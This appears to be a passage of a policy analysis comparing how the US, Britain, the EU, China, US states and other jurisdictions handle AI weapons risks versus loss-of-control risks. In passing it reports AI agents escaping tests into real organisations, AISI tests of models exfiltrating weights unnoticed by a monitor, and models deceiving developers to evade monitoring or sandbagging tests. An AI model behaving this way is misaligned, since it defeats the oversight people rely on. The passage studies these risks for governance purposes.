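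The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, so this seems to be a way to find errors without giving up much control or publishing the benchmark.

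Other parts of the order assign work less clearly to the obvious specialist. Trump asked the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, although the NSA and CISA know far more about the subject. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

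### The framework completed in August

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold is classified, and the White House has chosen not to publish the framework even though it is unclassified.

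Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review and reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

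*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive capability. The White House finished the framework weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. Such tests could identify a model capable of a similar break-in, but they would not show whether the model would attack without permission or stop when told to.

Developers seem to have had less choice in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Later in June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues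 that both cases confirmed an earlier prediction that the order would amount to compulsory preapproval.

The NSA's role may be larger still. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article does not give the reason for each decision, so some could have concerned biology or something else. But the known interventions went much further than anything American officials are known to have done about a model's CBRN capabilities.

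### A threshold that leaves out CBRN

The order's threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. The unpublished framework may be broader, because Axios reports that its definition of a covered model refers to "national security risks" without defining them.

Theo Bearman, a researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, wants the threshold to include CBRN capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research autonomously. Otherwise, Bearman argues, the government could fail to anticipate other dangers. O'Brien adds that companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. A review shortly before release could miss these models.

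The order's omission of CBRN is a problem for the institutional explanation in its original form. Congress had allowed the government to dismantle the Countering WMD Office about a month before the order, which might explain why nobody there argued for including chemical and biological weapons. But the NNSA still existed and had begun testing models for nuclear risks two years earlier. CBRN was already an established weapons category, and the drafters could have assigned the nuclear part of the threshold to the NNSA in one sentence, but they didn't.

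Officials' choice of the NSA fits the explanation, since Allison's model of government would predict that a code-breaking agency put in charge of a threshold would measure hacking. The choice would be stronger evidence if officials had made it before deciding which danger to address, but after Mythos Preview they probably started with the danger.

### The NSA and cryptography

The NSA's most direct reported intervention in AI research concerned cryptography, its oldest speciality. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some widely used encryption was mathematically weaker than believed. VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

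On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. As Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts, the agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that Google's research came to a near standstill in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering three further measures:

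- security clearances for people at AI companies who do sensitive cryptographic work
- limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a first look for the agency at any significant result in AI-assisted code-breaking

The companies responded with a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), which did not mention a pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and begun strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which cover a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to this encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

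The statement also contains a hint of disagreement with the NSA, as the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). That wording does not rule out a pause in one narrow field.

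The reported measures resemble much older ones. The NSA became alarmed in the 1970s when university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography, and in 1981 a study group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Giving the government a first look at AI companies' findings would apply a similar idea to a new group of researchers. In the 1990s the government also tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption, but ultimately failed.

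Geo News quotes the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian, who expects the new effort to fail too because foreign AI companies can do the research that American ones cannot. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees it. Soghoian's objection is persuasive over a period of years, but a pause of a few months could still be worthwhile if it gives banks and software companies time to replace weak encryption. A pause also delays the research that would identify what to replace first.

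Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or how they would be enforced. The Commerce Department has historically controlled exports of cryptography, so the NSA seems to have obtained a pause without a clear legal instrument, which is one of the five tests of a bureaucratic home. The NSA's expertise probably helped, as did the companies' reasons for keeping such findings secret. The companies had also seen in June what the government could do to a developer that refused a request.

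### Who acts and when

One reading of this history is that existing institutions determine who handles a risk, but they act when a capability is demonstrated. The NSA had the staff and skills for years, but Trump gave it a threshold to administer only after Mythos Preview. The other reading is that cyber confirms the original claim, because the government again took up a risk that already had agencies before one that had none.

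Each reading fits poorly with part of the record. If a demonstrated capability sets the timing, Biden would have waited before assigning work on CBRN, since nobody had shown by October 2023 that a chatbot could help someone much with a weapon. If existing agencies are enough, a cyber threshold would have appeared years earlier, and the 2026 order would have included CBRN.

The two readings may apply to different kinds of measure. An existing agency seems to be enough for measures that place little burden on developers, such as reports, roadmaps and new tests. Heavier measures, which delay or stop a developer's product, may also need a demonstration that convinces people outside the agency. Biden's CBRN and cyber tasks were mostly light for developers. The known heavier measures came after April 2026 and mostly concerned hacking or code-breaking.

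The NSA's records could help show whether Mythos Preview prompted the agency's testing of AI models. NSM-25 required the agency to develop rapid cyber tests by February 2025. If it did so and was already examining unreleased models before Mythos Preview, it was acting independently of the model, which only drew public attention to the work. If the agency began in earnest in April 2026, the demonstration determined the timing. VandeHei's account of the hidden reviews does not give their start date.

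Convincing evidence that a model substantially helps novices with a biological weapon would also be informative. If officials then added biology to the threshold within a few months, as they did for hacking after Mythos Preview, the timing would again seem to depend on what models can do. If they did not, the loss of the weapons offices would be a plausible reason.

Some evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when officials learned of two demonstrated problems at about the same time. AI companies were finding weaknesses in encryption, and AI agents had broken out of tests and into real organisations. On encryption, the NSA reportedly asked for a pause, and in December it warned the public and published instructions for replacing vulnerable systems. The main public response to the runaway agents was the voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that Mascellino describes.

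This suggests that a demonstration is not enough to produce a specific response when no agency is responsible for the threat. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption protects the government's own secrets and officials would have cared about it whichever agency was responsible. It also doesn't show whether having a responsible agency is enough without a demonstration. The clearest evidence would be an agency that delayed or stopped a model before anyone had shown it was dangerous, and no American weapons office is publicly known to have done so.

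## Governments with different institutions

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the United States, which has some of the world's largest counter-proliferation offices. If those offices explain why American officials focused most of their practical work on CBRN weapons, governments without them should treat CBRN and loss of control more evenly. Britain, the European Union, China and two American states provide a rough test of this prediction, because their counter-proliferation institutions range from extensive to almost none.

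The result depends on whether one counts the risks governments name in official texts or the means they give their agencies to act on them.

### Britain

The institutional explanation implies that Britain would put weapons first. Its chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down opened in 1916, and scientists there identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisonings. The site now belongs to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

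In February 2025, ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2023, the AI Security Institute and presented it largely as a weapons and crime unit. The announcement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the development of chemical and biological weapons as its first example of a serious AI risk, followed by cyberattacks and crime. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute worked closely with the defence laboratory to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of AI models. Both documents mention loss of control near the end, as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

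In practice the institute worked on both dangers from early on. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, and models' ability to act as agents. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six subjects, including "autonomous systems" and "dual-use science", which covers its chemical and biological work.

The autonomous systems team studies whether models could get around developers' controls, and whether they would try. It adapted methods from nuclear and aviation safety, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a disaster to the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The team then splits each dangerous ability into component skills and tests those. One set of 50 tasks covers the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, a model has to do a legitimate job while copying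 out a model's weights without a second AI system noticing.

The AI Security Institute deliberately leaves such detail on chemistry and biology out of its agenda. Its public documents are therefore a poor guide to how it divides its effort, and could easily make loss of control look like the larger programme. It does publish some of its weapons-related work, including a study on 26 October 2026 of open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. In the study, filtering the data before training was an effective safeguard, but further training might undo it.

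Britain had thus built much of its government capacity to work on loss of control while the United States was still assigning its first tests of autonomous behaviour. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders come from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AI companies. According to the House of Lords Library, one of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on making systems follow human intentions. A separate unit in the science ministry, the Central AI Risk Function, has coordinated work on AI risks since autumn 2023. MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, also warned in October 2025 of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

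The institute has the same weakness for both dangers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report from 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules. These include having no power to restrict or halt a model, no duty to report incidents, and no agreed definition of an unacceptable risk.

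The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers before it won the 2024 election, but its ministers had still not published a bill by January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. In October, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, they turned to cybersecurity law. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised to consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The National Cyber Security Centre and the institute were also working out how to respond to incidents involving agents.

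Days later the government proposed a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company, for instance, used its model. Smith objects that Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

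Ministers had talked about a new AI law for two years, but after a visible failure they tried to fit loss of control into the nearest existing programme. This is close to what Allison's model of government predicts. The model explains the institute's earlier work less well, because that work began well before the failures and did not come from any existing programme.

### The European Union

The EU has fewer weapons institutions of its own. European Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material, and EU law sets common export controls, but the member states run the weapons laboratories and hold most of the intelligence. The Commission's AI Office, however, has legal power over the developers of general-purpose models.

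Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The loss-of-control entry concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds this level.

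The Code applies only to companies that sign it, but the Act's duties apply to every developer of such a model. The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, whether the risk is a weapon or a loss of control. The office also hires outside experts on both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026), by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, notes that METR has a contract to help the office assess loss of control, under a tender that covered five systemic risks.

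The EU is the best case for the institutional explanation outside the United States. It has no weapons laboratory, and it gave the two risks the same legal standing and tools. The Commission's first reported investigations concern agents that escaped from tests. But the Commission also had an unusual advantage, since it could write a law and create an office for all systemic risks at once, while the White House had to divide its tasks among existing agencies.

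### China

China has nuclear weapons, a large chemical and biological defence establishment and long-standing export controls, which makes it more like the United States than like the EU. A simple version of the explanation would therefore predict that Chinese officials give weapons much higher priority than loss of control.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2025, does not do this. It warns that AI could spread knowledge about "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the English translation. It also warns that AI could escape human control, and its general principles include preventing loss of control. The Chinese text uses the same word, *shikong*, for AI escaping human control and for weapons knowledge escaping state control.

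This list of weapons adds missiles to CBRN and leaves out radiological weapons, but it matches the subjects on which China issued export-control rules between 1997 and 2002. Like their American counterparts, the drafters seem to have taken a category their own government already used and applied it to AI.

The framework is only guidance, so regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring it. The Cyberspace Administration, which policed online content for years before ChatGPT, has the most direct power over Chinese chatbots. Developers have to register public chatbots with it, and the required tests mostly concern the political and social content of the answers. The existing internet regulator, rather than a weapons office, shaped what Chinese officials check first.

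Loss of control has since become more prominent in official Chinese writing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had also mentioned human control when explaining its draft export controls.

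China has large weapons institutions, but its public statements have given loss of control at least as much attention as weapons. This is evidence only about public wording, since an essay does not fund any agency and China could be doing a great deal of secret work on AI and weapons.

### California and New York

American states have police bomb squads and hazardous-materials teams but no counter-proliferation services. They cannot run spies abroad, and nuclear secrets belong to the federal government. If an AI weapons trigger required counter-proliferation services, state laws would barely address CBRN.

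California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, names both dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
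- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The reporting rules cover control in more detail than weapons. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Help with a CBRN weapon is not listed separately and falls under a general entry for harm from any catastrophic risk.

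Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, a use that export controls would not cover. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither office can order a company to stop training or using a model.

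New York's RAISE Act originally put more emphasis on weapons. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" and crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human intervention". It did not define evading control as a catastrophic harm in itself, though it required developers to report some autonomous behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to follow California's law. Oversight went to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

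The original New York bill fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that every American bill it compared covered CBRN, and that most, but not all, also covered loss of control. The bills covered CBRN slightly more often even though the states have no weapons offices, so something other than the states' own institutions must explain the difference.

California chose an office experienced in emergencies to run its law, and New York chose one experienced in supervising companies. Neither state looked for a weapons specialist. These offices have no particular reason to favor CBRN, and the final laws treat the two risks much alike.

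### Twenty jurisdictions

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues allows a broader comparison across the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. It leaves out the United States and China. The team chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the sample is not random.

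Five researchers searched official sources for rules published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities (along with monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how binding it was and which risks it covered. They recorded a risk only if the text supported it, and they noted areas where a full search found nothing. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

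The 101 official documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of these (22%) are in binding law that is in force, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of them. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision.

Anyone hoping to compare CBRN and loss of control across all 382 provisions will be disappointed. Schwab and colleagues have not published that count, and they released their lists of documents, agencies and definitions without the records of individual provisions. Other researchers can request those records. The published text does give these partial counts, in which a provision that names both risks appears in both columns:

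| Provisions | CBRN uplift | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, all | 11 | 11 |
| Risk assessment before a model's release | 6 | 5 |
| Of these, in EU documents | 5 | 5 |
| Risk assessment by a public authority | 3 | 4 |
| Prohibitions | 1 | At least 4 |

Both risks appear in 11 risk-assessment provisions, compared with 21 each for cyberattacks and fundamental rights. The inclusion rules may have raised both counts of 11, because a document with no definition of general-purpose AI could enter the sample by addressing either risk, though this rule does not favour one risk over the other.

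Loss of control is ahead on prohibitions, mostly because the United Arab Emirates' ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales, which also has no counter-proliferation service, asks its agencies to check whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance. The state's assessment framework contains three of the four provisions on testing whether people can control a system. Only two provisions cover tests of human uplift, one in the EU's Code and one from the British institute.

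Almost all of these governments have joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and have criminal laws to match, so it would be wrong to conclude that they care little about CBRN. A legislature may see no need for another ban because making a nerve agent is already illegal, whether or not a chatbot helps, while no older law covers a model that resists shutdown. Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security, because many of the relevant rules are secret. Most government work on AI and CBRN probably takes place there, so the mapping cannot show that such work is absent.

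South Korea fits the explanation less well. It has a military command for CBRN defence and a nuclear-armed neighbour with a large stock of chemical weapons. It is also the only jurisdiction outside the EU with its own binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risks. Yet in setting out those duties, its AI law mentions neither CBRN nor loss of control and refers instead to broader subjects such as public health, financial stability and critical infrastructure. Having weapons institutions is evidently not enough to get CBRN into an AI law, because someone also has to involve them in the drafting.

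The mapping gives much stronger support to the general idea behind the explanation, that governments give new problems to existing institutions. Of the 144 agencies and other bodies it identifies, 113 existed before they took on general-purpose AI. Most are ministries, sector regulators and data protection authorities, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The rules also tend to cover areas that existing institutions already handle. Prohibitions are most common on manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where a country could often extend a law it already had. Financial regulators can get banks to follow AI guidance without a new statute because they already supervise the banks. Schwab and colleagues present this reliance on existing institutions as a hypothesis that fits their data and call for fieldwork to test it.

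### Copying between governments

Similar wording in different countries may show only that officials read the same documents. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The House of Lords Library quotes its warning about "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Anyone drafting an AI text after that could reuse this agreed wording, which lists misuse and control problems together.

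The drafters also shared advisers. Yoshua Bengio signed the Beijing statement on red lines, leads the International AI Safety Report, helped chair the drafting of the EU's Code, and sits on the advisory board of the British institute. American legislators also borrowed from one another. New York's final act follows California's, and CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 order. If legislators took the list of dangers from the same order, federal institutions may have shaped the state laws indirectly, which could explain how CBRN reached the laws of states that had no weapons offices.

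Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs in hundreds of societies because some societies might have copied their customs from others, and so would not be separate pieces of evidence. AI laws have the same problem, so twenty jurisdictions do not provide twenty independent tests. In the mapping, all but one of the provisions that call for assessing CBRN or loss of control before a model's release are in EU documents, so they are not independent of each other.

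Governments have copied institutions as well as wording. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like the British institute, and many of these countries had British help. The copies share the original's main weakness, which is that they lack the power to act on their results. Of the 11 jurisdictions in the mapping that have an evaluation body, only the EU gave it that power. Legal powers have spread much less easily, perhaps because a government has to find parliamentary time for them and withstand objections from affected companies.

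### Naming a risk and being able to act on it

Copying makes official wording a weak test of the claim, but the evidence still counts against it. Governments with and without weapons institutions name both risks, and the small advantage for CBRN in American bills appears in states without such institutions. The claim is therefore wrong if it is meant to explain which dangers officials mention.

It does better on the means to act:

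| Government | Specialists on CBRN and AI | Specialists on loss of control | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NNSA and its laboratories, with CAISI | A few at CAISI | Export controls, if foreigners have access |
| Britain | AI Security Institute, with the defence laboratory | AI Security Institute | None as of mid-November 2026 |
| European Union | AI Office, with contractors | AI Office, with contractors | Yes, under the AI Act |
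| China | Not public | Not public | Regulators can suspend a public service |
| California | None required by SB 53 | None required by SB 53 | None in SB 53 |

The gap between the two risks is widest in the United States, which relied most on existing weapons offices. It is narrow or absent in the EU and California, which each gave both risks to an office with no weapons background. The institutional explanation predicts this pattern, but three governments are a very small sample, and the United States differs from the other two in many ways.

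Britain's defence laboratory made work on chemical and biological risks easier, as expected, but ministers still hired people to study loss of control at about the same time. Existing institutions can therefore speed up work on weapons risks without slowing work on loss of control. A government that wants to work on loss of control can build the capacity within a year or two, and the lack of an office for it in Washington was partly a choice.

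## Other explanations for the focus on CBRN

In October 2023, President Biden's staff gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI could help with CBRN weapons, and gave nobody a similar deadline for loss of control. The fifth premise of the institutional explanation is that they did so because weapons offices already existed. But any of several other factors could have led to much the same order. AI companies had spent that summer warning about bioweapons, a wealthy foundation was paying for advisers and research on the subject, scientists had published some frightening demonstrations, and few politicians would oppose action against nerve agents.

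### The sequence from 2022 to 2024

The weapons offices appear late in the public record, which suggests they did not start the focus on CBRN. On 28 February 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the House Intelligence Committee that synthetic biology and AI were two threats that deserved more attention (RAND, 2023). He gave the Senate a similar message eight days later (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In July, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts and had briefed government officials (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). In September, another RAND researcher, Alstott, gave senators six recommendations on AI and biosecurity (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

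| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A drug-discovery company | Published an experiment in which its software proposed toxic molecules |
| October 2022 | Commerce Department | Restricted sales of AI chips to China, partly because of nuclear weapons |
| February and March 2023 | Matheny | Warned Congress about AI and biology |
| May 2023 | White House | Called in AI chief executives to discuss voluntary commitments |
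| June 2023 | Researchers at MIT | Described a classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemics |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies | Promised to test models for weapons risks, among others |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei | Asked senators to put national security risks first in testing |
| 19 September 2023 | Alstott and Anthropic | Alstott testified, and Anthropic published its first safety framework |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden | Signed the executive order with its CBRN tasks |
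| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI | Published trials that found little or no uplift |
| April 2024 | NNSA and Homeland Security | Began testing a model (NNSA) and finished the CBRN report (Homeland Security) |
| October 2024 | Biden | Signed NSM-25, which expanded the testing |

The weapons offices became involved after Biden assigned them work. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Countering WMD Office, told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the president had asked her department to look at CBRN threats, and that the secretary had then come to her office because it had the specialists. She described the companies' voluntary commitments as a "springboard" for her report.

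Officials may have been working on the subject in secret before then. The Congressional Research Service also notes, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, that American intelligence agencies discussed AI and biotechnology together in their public 2023 threat assessment. This did not amount to asking for an AI weapons trigger, but it shows that the pairing was familiar inside government before the companies testified.

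The outsiders also had ties to government. Matheny had worked in the White House and for the Director of National Intelligence. Alstott had managed research for the intelligence agencies, including work on AI and biosecurity. RAND runs four research centres for the federal government. A defender of the institutional explanation could plausibly argue that national security institutions trained the people who raised the alarm, but this is different from the claim about offices with mandates and budgets.

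### What the companies asked for

If companies drove the focus on CBRN, the government's priorities should resemble theirs, even in details that a weapons office would have no reason to choose.

Amodei sorted AI's dangers by when he expected them. He considered bias, copyright problems and misinformation already present. Within two or three years, he thought, AI might help many more people cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. He placed the risk of losing control of AI later. He told senators that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps toward a biological attack, though "incompletely and unreliably", and that without added safeguards there was a substantial risk of models filling in the rest by 2025 or 2026.

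He wanted testing for the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials to have "top priority", because he considered those dangers imminent and severe. He mentioned that the same regime could also include tests of whether a system could escape control. This order was partly tactical. He considered long-term risks so abstract and distant that they were "hard to approach from a policy perspective", and thought it might be best to begin with nearer risks "that serve as practice for them".

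This is the clearest reason anyone involved gave for starting with weapons, and it does not depend on weapons offices. By this reasoning, work on weapons is also preparation for work on loss of control. Events partly supported his view. The AI Safety Institute began with misuse, and by October 2024 it had orders to test for dangerous autonomous behaviour, though those orders lasted less than two years.

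Seven companies, including Anthropic, had made their voluntary commitments four days before he testified. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects to which they promised "significant attention" when testing new models:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- what happens when a model can use tools or control physical systems
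- models' ability to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies' list of risks puts weapons first, but they made the same promise about self-replication. The weapons entry also omits nuclear weapons, which Biden's order restored three months later with the standard phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear". The companies worried mainly about biology and had no obvious need for the full category, but federal drafters did because their agencies divide the work that way. This is slight evidence that government institutions changed the form of a concern that others had raised.

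The government only partly followed Amodei's suggestion that NIST oversee testing. Commerce put the AI Safety Institute at NIST, but Biden assigned the CBRN assessment and the nuclear testing tools to departments with weapons specialists.

The companies had a practical reason to welcome those specialists. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, recalled company employees saying that they had little expertise on AI and biology. He said the government had "thought about biology for a very long time" and could bring in experts from the Energy and Defense Departments. According to FedScoop, a report from Callahan's office had also identified companies' "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats as a danger in itself.

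The company explanation and the institutional one are hard to separate. Amodei told senators it would be natural for government to take the lead where it had specialised expertise. If government had lacked that expertise, Anthropic might still have warned about bioweapons, but it would have had less to ask government to do.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do about them. No AI company has a counter-proliferation service, so if weapons offices alone explain the gap between CBRN and loss of control, company frameworks should have treated the two risks about equally.

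Anthropic and OpenAI included both misuse and autonomy from the start. Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy. OpenAI followed in December with four categories, including CBRN and "model autonomy".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares 12 companies' safety policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The policies concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and hardly any company had committed to looking for unknown dangers. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described research questions instead of safeguards.

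The same imbalance appears in organisations that have no weapons offices. The companies may have copied it from governments, since most of the 12 published their policies after Biden's order. A simpler explanation is that they already knew roughly what to do about weapons. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and ban users who keep trying. There is no equally settled method for dealing with a model that might be deceiving its developer, and creating another government office would not have produced one.

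OpenAI's later changes suggest the same explanation. In April 2025 it split the CBRN category, keeping biological and chemical capability as a "tracked" category with thresholds and required safeguards, and moving nuclear and radiological capability to a list of subjects for further research. That list also included autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI tracked a danger only if it was plausible, severe, measurable, substantially new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

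OpenAI did not have to follow the boundaries between government departments. When it applied its own criteria, it grouped nuclear and radiological risks with most loss-of-control risks, outside the categories it tracked. A purely institutional account of the companies' priorities does not easily explain this, since nuclear weapons have the strongest institutions of all, but the grouping fits rather well with the view that people work first on what they can measure. OpenAI did continue to track one control-related danger, AI that can improve itself, so it did not simply separate weapons from everything else.

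### The dispute over funded advisers

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023, blamed outside money for the government's interest in catastrophic AI risks. The money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about human extinction.

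Open Philanthropy helped create the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. In 2023 the foundation also gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. Fortune (2023) described the network as covertly wielding influence.

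Two computer scientists quoted in the article, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, feared that a focus on speculative disasters would draw attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Raji also thought that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial ties to Moskovitz or his foundation.

The organisations disputed this:

- **Open Philanthropy:** Mike Levine said it took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and funded many people who did not share its concerns. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden large companies most.
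- **Horizon:** Remco Zwetsloot said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risk.
- **RAND:** Jeffrey Hiday said strict rules kept funders from influencing its findings, and that analysts could study catastrophic and other risks at the same time.
- **Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET):** Tessa Baker said it had complete independence in its research, although Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.
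- **CNAS:** Alexa Whaley said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources.

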